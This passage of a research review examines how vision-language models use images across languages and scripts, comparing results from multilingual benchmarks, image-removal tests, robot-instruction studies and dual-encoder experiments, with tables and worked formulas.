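In *IndicVisionBench*, Faraz, Akash and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on three models: Google's Gemini-2.5 Flash and Gemma-3-27B, and Chitrarth-1, a smaller model built for Indian languages. The questions were about 106 images of Indian food, festivals, buildings and other cultural subjects. Each question came in English and ten Indian languages, the six from the audit plus Gujarati, Malayalam, Odia and Punjabi. The models wrote their own answers, and GPT-4o graded each one from 0 to 10.

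The table shows the average grade without images and how much the images added to it. The columns for the Indian languages are averages of the ten scores that Faraz and colleagues report.

| Model and answer length | No image, English | No image, Indian languages | Image gain, English | Image gain, Indian languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chitrarth-1, short | 4.18 | 4.10 | 1.77 | 1.35 |
| Gemma-3, short | 3.25 | 4.18 | 3.73 | 2.47 |
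| Gemini-2.5, short | 4.14 | 4.59 | 4.08 | 3.34 |
| Chitrarth-1, long | 6.37 | 6.57 | 1.12 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3, long | 6.43 | 7.32 | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Gemini-2.5, long | 6.58 | 8.15 | 2.87 | 0.87 |

The image raised the grade in all 66 combinations of model, language and answer length. The smallest gain was 0.36 points, for Chitrarth-1's long answers in Tamil. With only 106 images, a gain that small could be due to chance.

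On average, images raised grades more in English than in the Indian languages for every model. For Gemma and Gemini, this is largely because their English grades without images were so low. Without images, both models scored lower in English than in any of the ten Indian languages, on both short and long answers. With images, Gemini's long answers scored 9.45 in English and 9.03 in the Indian languages, a gap of about 0.4 points. Without images, they scored 1.6 points lower in English, so the image added 2.0 points more in English. Taken literally, these figures mean the image helped more than three times as much in English, even though the final grades were nearly equal.

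Faraz and colleagues don't explain the low English grades. The models may have detected the missing picture more often in English and declined or hedged, as Qwen2.5-VL-7B did in the audit. Or GPT-4o may have graded vague or invented answers more strictly in English. Counting the refusals in each language would help decide between these explanations.

Long answers about pictures the model was not shown still averaged 8.15 out of 10, which also suggests that this kind of grading is lenient. A long answer can earn credit for general facts about a festival or dish that the question mentions. Gemini models also drafted the questions, which human reviewers then corrected, so Gemini's guesses may resemble the expected answers. Short answers need more specific detail, and images made a larger difference to them for all three models.

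Some questions in the same benchmark contain a false assumption that the model has to reject. On these, with the images present, Gemini scored 6.14 in English and an average of 4.77 in the Indian languages. That gap of 1.4 points is far larger than its gap of 0.3 on the short answers in the table. Gemini may rely more on the wording of questions in Indian languages than in English. But rejecting a false assumption also takes cultural knowledge and a readiness to contradict the user, so the gap could have other causes.

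### Whether the model notices that the image is missing

Models often answer confidently about images they never received. The MIRAGE study removed the images from several benchmarks, including the medical sets VQA-RAD and MedXpertQA-MM. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models kept 60% to 99% of the accuracy they had with the images, and the medical benchmarks were consistently near the top of that range. These percentages include lucky guesses, so they overstate the models' ability to answer without the images. But the models also described the missing images in detail and then reasoned from those descriptions.

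Without an image, the models scored higher when they answered as though they had one than when the researchers told them to guess, the technology news site The Decoder reported. Two research teams could therefore remove the same pictures from the same questions and get different image gains because only one team told the model that the picture was missing.

The same thing could happen between two languages in a single test. If a model invents a picture when asked in Hindi but declines to answer when asked in English, its English image gain is inflated. The refusals in the Indian audit are consistent with this explanation, which may also account for the low English grades in *IndicVisionBench*.

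The model's written reasoning doesn't show whether it used the picture, since it may mention details of an image the model never received. The refusal experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that a blank image is the better control, but a model asked to count melons can still reply that a blank image contains none.

Comparing a model's accuracy on questions with and without pictures is not an image-removal test, because the two sets contain different questions. If a model does much worse on Kangaroo mathematics contest problems with figures than on those without, the problems with figures may simply be harder.

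### One language in three scripts

*Beyond 'One Language, One Script'* (Singh, Pawar and Reddiboina, 2026) tested models in a single language, Punjabi, and varied only the script. Punjabi has three scripts in common use: Gurmukhi in India, Shahmukhi (based on the Arabic script) in Pakistan, and Roman letters, mainly online and among emigrants. The paper's benchmark, PuMVR, has 375 four-option questions on subjects such as festivals, landmarks, visual analogies and text in images. Ten models answered the questions in each script, with and without the images. The benchmark can show whether the image gain depends on the script of the prompt, but it cannot measure a language gap because it has no English version.

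The image helped in all 30 combinations of model and script. The smallest gain was 7.5 points, for Llama-3.2-11B in Shahmukhi, where accuracy rose from 38.4% to 45.9%. If the image changed a fifth of the results, the 95% interval for that gain would run from about 3 to 12 points, so even this gain is probably real.

The table shows Singh and colleagues' scores averaged over the four commercial models (GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast) and over the six open ones. It also shows the gain from adding the image as a share of the errors made without it, because a model that already answers most questions correctly has less room to improve.

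| Models and measure | Gurmukhi | Shahmukhi | Roman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial, accuracy without image | 73.3% | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| Commercial, image gain | 18.8 | 19.8 | 25.0 |
| Commercial, gain as a share of errors | 70% | 59% | 69% |
| Open, accuracy without image | 43.2% | 40.6% | 37.8% |
| Open, image gain | 22.7 | 16.4 | 26.5 |
| Open, gain as a share of errors | 40% | 28% | 43% |

The commercial models answered well over half of the questions correctly without seeing the pictures, whereas guessing would get 25% right. Many of the answers can evidently be worked out from the wording of the questions, the options and general knowledge about Punjab.

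Singh and colleagues conclude that images raise accuracy but do not fix a model's weak grasp of a script. Their example is GPT-4o, which gained 16.8 points from the image in both Gurmukhi and Shahmukhi and so remained about four points worse in Shahmukhi. Although the gains were equal, the image removed 56% of GPT-4o's errors in Shahmukhi and 65% in Gurmukhi, because the model made more errors in Shahmukhi to begin with.

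Images also narrowed the gap between Gurmukhi and Roman letters. The ten models averaged 7.0 points higher in Gurmukhi without images, but only 2.2 points higher with them. Singh and colleagues suggest that models rely on memorised patterns in the better-resourced scripts. In their results, eight of the ten models did best in Gurmukhi, which doesn't support their description of Roman as often the best-performing script.

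Shahmukhi shows the opposite pattern in the open models. With the images, they scored 8.9 points lower in Shahmukhi than in Gurmukhi, and 6.3 of those points come from a smaller image gain. In the commercial models, the gap was 6.0 points with the images and slightly larger without them. As with a language gap, the open models' smaller image gain in Shahmukhi could come from poor understanding of the question as well as from a weak link between its words and the picture.

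Three of the open models, Llama-3.2-11B, InternVL2.5-26B and Kimi-VL, scored about the same or slightly better without images in Shahmukhi than in Roman letters. Adding the image raised their scores by 7.5, 13.3 and 11.5 points in Shahmukhi, compared with 25.6, 26.9 and 24.0 in Roman letters. This is weak evidence that the models handle text equally well in both scripts but fail to use the image in Shahmukhi. Their scores without images were only 32% to 38%, which is too close to guessing to be a good measure of how well they handle the text.

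Answer-extraction failures are unlikely to explain these differences. Singh, Pawar and colleagues (2026) checked all 11,250 responses from the runs with images in *Not Truly Multilingual*, a related study of the same 375 questions. In 99.59% of the errors, the model clearly chose the wrong option, and the rest were empty responses. They did not check the runs without images, so refusals could still have lowered some of those scores.

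Changing the script affected individual answers more than the averages suggest. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of the questions correctly in Gurmukhi, but answered only 78.1% correctly in all three scripts. For Llama-3.2-11B, the figures were 62.1% and 27.5%.

Another experiment in *Beyond 'One Language, One Script'* varied the script of the text in the picture separately from the script of the question. When the picture contained Gurmukhi text, Llama-3.2-11B's accuracy differed by 55 percentage points between its best and worst question scripts, and Qwen2-VL-7B's differed by 50. When the picture contained Roman text, three of the four commercial models did equally well whatever the script of the question. The differences that Singh and colleagues discuss are all multiples of five points, which suggests that each condition had only about 20 questions. Even so, the largest differences would be hard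 to attribute to chance.

The script of the question can also affect which parts of a picture a model mentions. When Singh and colleagues asked GPT-4o about a picture of a festival, it concentrated on signs of Sikh culture if the question was in Gurmukhi and mentioned Islamic features if the question was in Shahmukhi.

Accuracy often fell when the models were also asked to reason in five steps before answering. Gemini-2.5-Flash dropped from 93.9% to 59.5% in Gurmukhi but stayed almost level in Shahmukhi. The paper's settings limit every response to 128 tokens, which is short for five steps of reasoning, so some responses may have ended before the model reached an answer. The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence that the models reason differently in each script.

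### When a picture makes an answer worse

A real image can make an answer worse in English too. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) tests this by having VLMs rate words for concreteness (how far a word refers to something one can see or touch) and imagery (how easily it calls up a mental picture). The task doesn't need a picture, so a rating of "justice", for example, should be the same whatever photograph accompanies the question.

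To test whether the pictures were influencing the ratings, the researchers added a sentence to five versions of the prompt stating that the image was irrelevant, then compared the errors with and without it. In one of the two word lists, the warning reduced errors most consistently for words that are hard to picture. In the other, the benefit depended on the model and the group of words. Where the warning reduced errors, the picture had probably been making the ratings less accurate.

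A picture could distract a model in the same way on an ordinary benchmark. Some benchmark questions can be answered from the text alone, and on those an irrelevant or confusing image can only lower accuracy. If such questions outnumber the ones that need the picture, a model could answer fewer questions correctly with real images than with blank ones in every language, including English. A lower score with real images than with blank ones in Tamil or Swahili is therefore evidence of a language effect only if the same model gains more from the real images on the same questions in English.

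## The view that the model is weak in the language itself

On this view, the model processes images equally well whatever the language of the prompt, and the errors come from its language backbone. The backbone either misinterprets the question or interprets it correctly but cannot reason well in that language, so it fails to make good use of the information extracted from the image.

Two earlier results fit this view. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did worse in Hindi than in English even without images, and adding an English translation to the Kangaroo problems removed most of its gap between high- and low-resource languages. The translation added no visual information, but English words may also be easier for the model to connect to a picture.

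### From a misread question to a small image gain

A simple formula shows how much weak language ability can reduce the image gain without any fault in vision. Suppose a model understands a share u of the questions in some language. On those, it scores a with the real image and b with a blank one. On the rest, it guesses whatever the image. Then

image gain = u × (a − b)

Suppose, hypothetically, that a model correctly answers 80% of the questions it understands when shown real images (a) and 40% when shown blank ones (b), and scores 25% by guessing on questions it doesn't understand. If it understands every question in English, its image gain is 40 points. If it understands only half the questions in another language, it scores 52.5% with real images and 32.5% with blank ones, a gain of 20 points. The gap between the languages with real images is 27.5 points, made up of a 20-point difference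 in image gain and a 7.5-point difference in blank-image scores. Most of the gap therefore appears to involve the image, even though it is caused entirely by the model's weaker understanding of the other language.

This formula cannot produce a below-blank result as long as images help on the questions the model understands. For the gain to be negative, the real image has to do harm somewhere. If it lowers accuracy on the misunderstood questions by d points, the gain becomes

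image gain = u × (a − b) − (1 − u) × d

If u is 0.5, d would have to exceed 40 points, which is impossible because guessing yields only 25%. If u is 0.2, d has to exceed only 10 points. On these numbers, a below-blank result can occur only if the model understands fewer than about 38% of the questions and the picture makes its guesses worse.

One hypothesis is that the picture distracts the model. A model that recognises only a word or two of the question may choose the option that names the most prominent object in the picture. Test writers often include such options as traps. With a blank image, the model would guess and sometimes be right.

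The closest experiments, in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025), gave four models an image with a caption that contradicted it, such as a picture of a car captioned as a horse, and asked about either the image or the caption. Accuracy fell for almost every model on every dataset. Conflicting information can evidently lead to wrong answers, but the experiments did not vary the language of the prompt and do not show how an image affects a model that has misread the question.

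Another hypothesis is that a real image changes the language of the reply. A program that checks for a Tamil answer may then mark a correct English one wrong. There is evidence that images changed the reply language in older models, but none that a real image has a stronger effect than a blank one.

### Replying in English because of an image

*Why do LLaVA Vision-Language Models Reply to Images in English?* (Hinck, Holtermann and colleagues, 2024) tested four LLaVA-type models on 7,740 tasks in 14 languages. Each model received every task twice, once with an image and once with a written description in its place. Since the two versions carried roughly the same information, any change in the language of the reply should come from the image. A program identified the language of each reply, and the researchers labelled 1,000 replies by hand to correct for its errors.

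Adding the image made the models reply in the language of the prompt less often. The share of such replies fell by 5.9 to 13.7 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5-7B, depending on the benchmark, and by 42.9 to 52.9 points for LLaVA-Gemma-2B.

To find the cause, Hinck and colleagues trained 14 versions of LLaVA, varying the backbone, the vision encoder or the language of the training data. The original backbone, Vicuna, was trained mostly on English. They replaced it with Yi, a Chinese–English model, or with LeoLM, which had extra training in German. The table shows how each change altered the effect of the image on the share of replies in the right language. A positive number means the image reduced that share by less.

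| Change to the model | Chinese prompts | German prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Bilingual backbone | +17 points | +7 points |
| Vision encoder trained without text | −20 points | −11 points |
| Training data machine-translated into the prompt language | −16 points | −37 points |

Only the bilingual backbone helped. Surprisingly, translated training data did harm, and the researchers suggest that the translations may have been poor.

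They also changed the backbone's internal state while it was running. They recorded that state for the sentence "Describe this image in detail" in English and in the target language, at a layer about a third of the way through, and subtracted one from the other. Adding this difference at the same layer for every generated token reduced the loss in all four models, by 5.5 to 17 points. The fix used only text, and it shows that the backbone can be steered back to the right language. It does not prove that the problem starts in the backbone, since a later correction can compensate for an earlier fault.

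The experiment provides little evidence about accuracy. Hinck and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge whether the answers were correct, but none of the three changes had an effect distinguishable from zero. For the Chinese backbone, the 95% interval ran from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 50. A model that answers a German question in English may still have interpreted the question correctly.

Pikabea, Lacunza and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Breaking Language Barriers in Visual Language Models via Multilingual Textual Regularization*, that a multilingual backbone is not enough to prevent the problem. They built a VLM on Salamandra, a language model trained on 35 European languages. After visual training in English only, the VLM captioned pictures in German 2.7% of the time when prompted in German. The figures for Spanish, French, Dutch and Russian were between 3.8% and 12.2%.

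They then repeated the training with about 315,000 text-only examples, many of them in other languages, mixed in with millions of English examples with images. The share of German prompts answered in German rose to 88.7%. The equivalent share reached 92.9% for Spanish but only 52.9% for Russian. Scores on four English image benchmarks changed by less than three points. When the researchers left German out of the added text, the model answered only 5.4% of German prompts in German, so the benefit barely carried over from the other languages.

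Averaging the new model's weights with those of the original backbone restored even more German (94.1%), but accuracy on diagram questions fell from 75.4% to 57.2%.

Visual training can therefore suppress a language that the backbone could use before. This complicates the view that the backbone is weak in the language, because a text-only test of the original backbone may overstate how well the finished VLM can use that language.

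Some commercial models had the same fault. In *VLURes* (2025), a benchmark in English, Japanese, Swahili and Urdu, GPT-4o-mini replied mainly in English when the target language was Urdu, and the researchers had to repeat those runs. The fault is probably rare in the strongest recent models. The chart benchmark MInfoVisQA required answers in the language of the question, and GPT-6-Astra averaged 82.6% on questions in 23 languages other than English.

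### Robots that follow instructions

Robot-control models offer another way to measure how much a model understands, because researchers can remove the instruction and see what the robot does. These models take a camera image and a written instruction and output movements, and developers usually build them by further training an existing VLM on recordings of robots.

In *Beyond English*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) translated the instructions of LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, into Chinese, French, Russian and Arabic. The table shows how many points the success rate fell compared with English instructions.

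| Robot model | Base VLM | Chinese | French | Russian | Arabic | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | PaliGemma | 39.6 | 38.0 | 41.8 | 41.4 | 43.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Prismatic | 28.6 | 28.6 | 27.8 | 29.8 | 27.5 |
| ABot-M0 | Qwen-VL | 11.8 | 30.3 | 30.6 | 31.6 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3-VL with a GR00T-style action module | Qwen3-VL | 6.1 | 33.0 | 38.8 | 36.0 | 48.0 |

PaliGemma and Prismatic learned mainly from English, according to Chen and colleagues. Instructions in any other language helped the robots built on them little or not at all. The Qwen models had learned from Chinese as well as English, and the robots built on them followed Chinese instructions fairly well but did much worse in the other three languages.

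The effect was largest in LIBERO-Goal, where different tasks start from almost the same scene, so the robot cannot infer the task from what it sees. The Qwen3-VL robot in the last row succeeded 97.5% of the time in English, 95.5% in Chinese and 10.5% in French. In another set, where the scene reveals more about the task, it succeeded 83.0% of the time in French. A failure to understand the words can go unnoticed when the picture alone suggests the right action.

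Keeping the important verbs and nouns in English and translating the rest reduced the losses considerably. For π0.5, the loss in French fell from 38.0 points to 12.1. This suggests that the robots were failing to recognise individual words. But some failures came later in the task. One robot, told in Chinese to put the cream cheese in the basket, went for the cream cheese but failed to complete the task.

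Bad translations are unlikely to explain losses this large. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) translated LIBERO instructions into nine other languages, including Chinese, French and Arabic, then back into English. Robot-control models behaved the same way on the original and back-translated instructions 98% to 99% of the time.

The view that the backbone never learned the language is harder to defend for French, which has plenty of text online. A recent Qwen model should easily understand a short French command such as "turn on the stove". English-only robot training may have weakened an ability the model already had, as visual training did to Salamandra's German. The comparison between base VLMs also doesn't isolate the effect of training text, because the Qwen models differ from PaliGemma and Prismatic in their image data and in many other ways.

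### Captions that differ by one word

*MultiInpaintCOCO* (Manea, Libovický and Rösch, 2026) directly tests whether accuracy follows the amount of text in a language. It starts with 953 pairs of images that differ in one detail, such as a man feeding an elephant over a fence and the same man feeding a giraffe. The English captions for each pair differ only in that detail. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the captions into 13 more languages.

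A model has to pick the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. An example counts as correct only if all four choices are right. VLMs must also get them right with the options in both orders, so guessing would succeed on about 1 example in 256. The instructions stayed in English and only the captions changed language. Switching the instructions to French lowered accuracy but left the differences between languages much the same.

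Manea and colleagues tested five VLMs and seven dual encoders. A dual encoder turns the image and the text into separate vectors and measures how similar they are, without writing an answer. The table shows four of the VLMs and, at the bottom, two of the dual encoders.

| Model | English | Russian | Greek | Hindi | Azerbaijani |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.3% | 69.8% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 50.4% |
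| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71.4% | 68.6% | 57.1% | 52.8% | 33.5% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 56.9% | 61.0% | 58.7% | 52.3% | 42.5% |
| Aya-Vision-8B | 49.6% | 37.9% | 40.7% | 30.1% | 12.5% |
| SigLIP2 SO400M | 70.5% | 69.8% | 65.9% | 61.1% | 42.7% |
| MEXMA-SigLIP2 | 67.8% | 67.9% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 65.7% |

Azerbaijani had the lowest average accuracy by far. It also has the least text in FineWeb2, a large collection of web pages, at 29 gigabytes compared with 6,400 for Russian. For each model, the researchers ranked the languages by accuracy and by amount of web text, then measured how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation averaged 0.56 across models and was 0.76 for Gemma 3, 0.75 for Qwen3-VL and 0.21 for MEXMA-SigLIP2.

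Other properties of the languages predicted accuracy less well on average. The correlation was 0.53 for the number of Wikipedia articles, 0.46 for grammatical similarity to English and 0.37 for the number of native speakers. These differences are too small to rank the causes. With 14 languages, a single correlation must reach roughly 0.54 to be statistically significant, and the properties are correlated with one another.

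Japanese is an exception. It has about as much web text as German, but its average accuracy was the second lowest, mainly because the SigLIP2 models did badly in it.

### The number of tokens

A backbone's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, can be another source of weakness. If it was designed around English and a few other languages, it may keep a common English word whole but break a common Greek or Hindi word into many fragments. The backbone then has to assemble the word's meaning from pieces that mean little by themselves.

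MultiInpaintCOCO suggests that a backbone can overcome a tokenizer that splits some languages into more tokens. Manea and colleagues report that the Qwen tokenizers split Greek and Hindi captions into 2.8 times as many tokens as English ones, but that models do about as well in these languages as in others. Their token counts imply a larger difference. The average caption takes 11.5 tokens in English, 50.9 in Greek and 49.0 in Hindi, more than four times as many.

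Accuracy in Greek and Hindi depends on the model. Qwen3-VL scored only 1.8 and 2.8 points lower in these languages than in English, while Qwen2.5-VL, which splits the captions into the same tokens, scored 14.3 and 18.6 points lower. Heavy splitting therefore does not prevent good accuracy, though it may have made the languages harder for the older model to learn. Azerbaijani captions average only 22.0 tokens, yet both models did far worse on them. Across all the models and languages, the correlation between needing fewer tokens and higher accuracy was just 0.30.

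### Preferring the English caption

Manea and colleagues also showed the models one image with two captions in different languages, only one of them correct. Most models made more mistakes in favour of English than against it. The models chose a wrong English caption over a correct Azerbaijani one about 24 more times per 100 examples than the reverse. The average difference across all 13 languages was 9. These figures are differences between two kinds of error and do not mean that the models usually picked the wrong English caption.

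Gemma 3 had the strongest preference for English, and Qwen3-VL had almost none. Manea and colleagues argue that the preference is more than a side effect of low accuracy, because it persists in models that can otherwise make the correct match.

Weak language ability could still produce much of the imbalance. If a model can hardly read Azerbaijani and sees an English caption that is right except for one word, choosing the caption it understands is a reasonable guess. The model will then be right whenever the English caption is correct and wrong whenever the Azerbaijani one is.

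The models made few mistakes when the wrong caption described a completely different picture. That doesn't rule out the explanation, because a model can reject an English caption that plainly doesn't fit the picture and never process the alternative.

### Scarce text or scarce captions

The main objection to the evidence from web text is that languages with little text also have few captioned images. Accuracy in Azerbaijani could be low because the backbone was trained on too little Azerbaijani text, or because the model was trained on too few images with Azerbaijani captions. The correlation would look the same either way. Viveiros, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *TowerVision*, note that good multilingual text is fairly abundant while good multilingual image–text data is scarce, so the shortage of captions may be the more serious problem.

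Tests of dual encoders trace the problem to the text side but do not resolve it. *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (2026) used the same vision encoder for prompts in 13 languages and recorded which regions of an image the model matched to a word. For Arabic, Basque and Luxembourgish words, these regions agreed less with those for the English word than they did for words in better-resourced languages. The difference was no smaller in the larger of the two models.

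Results from MEXMA-SigLIP2, which pairs a SigLIP vision encoder with a different text encoder, also support this view. It scored 2.1 points lower in Azerbaijani than in English, while SigLIP2 SO400M scored 27.8 points lower. But a text encoder of this kind must both represent the language and match it to pictures, and either ability could be the weak one.

A better test keeps the pictures and captions fixed and changes only the language model. Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *See It from My Perspective*, did this with two models of the same size, each trained on two trillion tokens. Llama 2 had learned mostly from English, and Baichuan 2 from a balanced mix of English and Chinese. The researchers connected each to the same vision encoder and trained the combined models on the same images, with captions in English, in Chinese or half in each language.

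Cultural bias here is accuracy on Western images divided by accuracy on East Asian ones, so 1 means no bias. On questions about images from English-speaking countries and China, switching the prompts from English to Chinese lowered the ratio from 1.45 to 1.17 with Baichuan 2 but barely changed it with Llama 2, where it was 1.50 in Chinese. Using captions in both languages had no consistent effect on questions with factual answers.

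The backbone mattered even more on a subjective task, naming the emotion a painting evokes. For paintings that English and Chinese speakers had judged in opposite ways, the ratio under Chinese prompts was 2.47 with Llama 2 and 1.23 with Baichuan 2. When the researchers mapped the backbones' internal states to their nearest words, Llama 2's states corresponded to English words even while writing Chinese, whereas Baichuan 2's corresponded to words in both languages.

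This is good evidence that text alone can change how a model interprets images, but weaker evidence about the language gap. Baichuan 2's advantage may have come from knowing more about Chinese food and customs, rather than from reading Chinese questions better. A ratio can also fall because accuracy on Western images drops.

Viveiros and colleagues compared Gemma 2 as a backbone with Tower+, a version of Gemma 2 that had received further multilingual training. They also compared English-only visual training with training that added other languages. The table shows the change in accuracy on ALM-Bench, a set of questions about culture, for models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters.

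| Change | Model size | English questions | Multilingual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower+ backbone instead of Gemma 2 | 2B | +2.1 | +6.0 |
| Tower+ backbone instead of Gemma 2 | 9B | +4.0 | +3.7 |
| Multilingual data added to visual training | 2B | +7.8 | +14.0 |
| Multilingual data added to visual training | 9B | +6.4 | +4.1 |

Both changes raised the multilingual scores, and in the smaller model each raised them more than the English scores. In the larger model, English gained about as much or more, so a better backbone did not narrow the gap between languages. The added data included questions about local culture, so it may have helped partly by teaching the model new facts rather than by improving its command of the languages. Translated captions slightly lowered the multilingual scores at both sizes when they were used at the earlier stage, in which only the connector was being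 trained.

Image data also helped the robots. Chen and colleagues trained the Qwen3-VL robot on translated questions about pictures as well as on robot tasks. They also added a penalty when its internal states for a translated question differed from those for the English version. The success rate with French instructions rose from 62.3% to 89.5%, while the rate with English stayed at 95.3%.

Even when only the backbone is changed, there is some doubt about which ability has improved. A backbone trained on more Chinese text may understand Chinese questions better, which would mean the original model was misreading them. It may also represent Chinese words more like their English equivalents, so that what the model learned from English captions carries over to Chinese. In that case, the original model could understand the words but could not connect them to the picture.

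## The view that the link between words and image fails in some languages

A vision-language model can process text in a language well and still fail to connect its words to what a picture shows. It may translate the Tamil word for "melon" correctly and use it well in a sentence, yet fail to find the melons in a photograph when the question is in Tamil. On this view, the model learns languages from text but learns what things look like from captioned images, and most of the captions are in English. English words become linked directly to image vectors, while a Tamil word is linked to them only through the similarity between its internal representation and that of the English word. The two representations may be similar enough for the model to converse in Tamil but not to pick out an object in an image.

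A failure to link words to the image in some languages would explain some results that don't fit well with the view that the model is weak in the language itself. Robots built on Qwen models barely followed French commands, although the underlying models almost certainly understand French. Several models preferred a wrong English caption to a correct one in another language. Three open models did about equally well in two Punjabi scripts without images, but adding images helped far more in one script than in the other.

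If the link between words and image is at fault, a model should lose more accuracy in the weaker language on a task with images than on a matched task that uses the same sentences without images. The Indian audit only partly fits this prediction, since more than half of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's gap remained without the images. But the audit removed the pictures without replacing them, so many of its questions became unanswerable. A better test replaces each picture with text that gives the same information.

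### Matching sentences to topics and to pictures

*MVL-SIB* (Schmidt, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) is such a test in 205 languages. The researchers started with 1,004 Wikipedia sentences that professional translators had already translated. Each sentence belongs to one of seven topics, such as sports, politics or health, and the researchers chose ten pictures for each topic by hand. In one task, the model gets pictures of a topic and picks the matching sentence from four options. In the other, it gets one or more sentences and picks the matching picture from four options.

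The text versions of both tasks replace each picture with the name of its topic. The instructions and topic names stay in English, and guessing would score 25%. A model has to understand the same sentences in both versions, so a weak command of the language should lower both scores. All the models named the topics of the pictures correctly when asked directly, so recognising the pictures was not the difficulty.

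The table compares English with the 51 languages in the lowest-resource group. The first three rows show scores for choosing a sentence to match one picture or topic name, and the last three show scores for choosing a picture or topic name to match five sentences. The text below explains the picture share, which is calculated from these scores.

| Task and model | English, topic name | English, picture | Lowest group, topic name | Lowest group, picture | Picture share, English | Picture share, lowest group |
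|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a sentence, GPT-4o-mini | 88.5% | 68.3% | 73.9% | 56.9% | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Choose a sentence, Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.7% | 65.8% | 55.3% | 39.6% | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Choose a sentence, InternVL2.5-8B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 58.1% | 46.1% | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Choose a picture, GPT-4o-mini | 99.1% | 89.1% | 92.1% | 77.2% | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Choose a picture, Qwen2-VL-7B | 97.5% | 68.6% | 79.8% | 46.6% | 0.60 | 0.39 |
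| Choose a picture, InternVL2.5-8B | 99.0% | 68.7% | 80.9% | 46.2% | 0.59 | 0.38 |

Schmidt and colleagues conclude that models' ability to use images declines faster than their ability to use text as languages become scarcer. Measured in points, only one of the two tasks supports this. The picture version lowered accuracy by 4 to 5 points more in the lowest group than in English when the models chose a picture, but by 3 to 7 points less when they chose a sentence. The drop was also smaller in the lowest group than in English when the models chose a picture to match one sentence instead of five.

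Points are a poor measure here, because a model that scores 55% with topic names is only 30 points above chance and has less to lose. The picture share allows for this:

picture share = (accuracy with pictures − 25) / (accuracy with topic names − 25)

If a model understands some fraction of the sentences and guesses on the rest, halving that fraction halves both the numerator and the denominator, so the share stays the same. Weak language ability of this simple kind therefore can't lower the share, but a weaker link between words and pictures can. The share is lower in the lowest group in all six rows. It falls only a little for GPT-4o-mini and by about a third for Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-8B when they choose a picture.

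This is the most direct evidence for the view, but it isn't conclusive, because understanding is usually partial. A model that recognises one word in a Swahili sentence may be able to choose "sports" from a list of topics but be unsure which of four photographs fits. Partial understanding could therefore lower scores more on the picture task, which is harder. The share also rose for two smaller models when they chose a sentence, but their scores in the lowest group were so close to chance that the ratio is unreliable.

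Larger models had a smaller difference between the picture and text versions. In the lowest-resource languages, such as N'Ko and Tamazight, no model did better than chance at choosing a sentence to match pictures.

### Where a word points in an image

Dual encoders can show which part of a picture a single word matches. *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual*, which kept the vision encoder the same for every language, used 11 nouns, including "car", "road" and "traffic sign", and 210 photographs taken on roads. For each noun in each language, the researchers marked the patches of the image that matched it most strongly. They then compared this region with the one for the English word:

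overlap = patches in both regions / patches in at least one region

If the English word "bicycle" matches ten patches, the Basque word matches eight, and six of these are the same, then twelve patches match at least one of the words and the overlap is 6/12, or 0.5.

The average overlap in nine well-resourced languages was 0.61 in both models. In Arabic, Basque and Luxembourgish it was 0.50 in the smaller model and 0.46 in the larger one.

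The larger model improved by 0.03 on Arabic but got worse by 0.06 on Basque and 0.08 on Luxembourgish. Three languages are too few to establish why, but the researchers suggest that Arabic is common enough in the training captions for a larger model to learn it better, while Basque and Luxembourgish are too rare.

Overlap is measured against the English word's region, not against a person's outline of the object. A low overlap therefore shows that the regions for two languages differ, but not which one is wrong. The regions differ considerably even for languages with plentiful captions, such as French and German, where the overlap is 0.61.

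The words in low-resource languages still matched some part of the image strongly. On average, their strongest match was 98% as strong as the English word's in the smaller model and 91% as strong in the larger one. The model still responded to the Basque word, but in a different part of the image.

If a model strongly links a word to the wrong object, rather than to none, it could also score lower with the image than with a blank one. A distracting picture could have the same effect. No one has shown that wrong links cause this in a VLM, and a dual encoder that matches single nouns to road scenes is quite different from a model that answers questions.

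### Where the text encoder goes wrong

*Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (Han, Moon and colleagues, 2026) examines where inside a text encoder the failure occurs. It tests two dual encoders, MetaCLIP-2 and SigLIP-2, on picking the right caption for each of 1,000 images. MetaCLIP-2 averaged 78.1% in six well-resourced languages and 44.1% in Bengali, Filipino, Hindi, Swahili and Telugu. SigLIP-2 averaged 63.3% and 21.7% for the same two groups.

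The researchers first tested whether information about a caption's language was crowding out its meaning. A simple classifier could tell from a caption's final vector which of 13 languages it was in, with over 99% accuracy. When the researchers removed this information, so that the classifier did no better than chance, caption matching changed by at most 1.5 points on average in either group of languages.

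The researchers then intervened earlier in the encoder, which gathers a caption's meaning into its internal state at an end-of-sentence token. They replaced that state for a Swahili caption with the state for the English caption of the same image, then let MetaCLIP-2's last three layers run as usual. Accuracy in Swahili rose from 22.1% to 69.1%, almost matching the 69.4% in English.

The replacement state carries the content of the English caption, which makes that recovery less surprising. But the recovery shows that the last layers work well when they receive a good state, so the fault must arise before them. Not just any English-like state will do, since the state from an unrelated English caption lowered average accuracy in the five low-resource languages to 7.7%.

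In ordinary use, a model won't have an English version of the caption, so Han and colleagues also tried a repair that doesn't need one. They retrained only the first few layers of the text encoder (four in MetaCLIP-2 and three in SigLIP-2) on English captions and their machine translations into ten languages, without images. For each caption, the target was the average of the original encoder's vectors for all 11 versions, so the training pulled the vectors for translations of the same sentence closer together.

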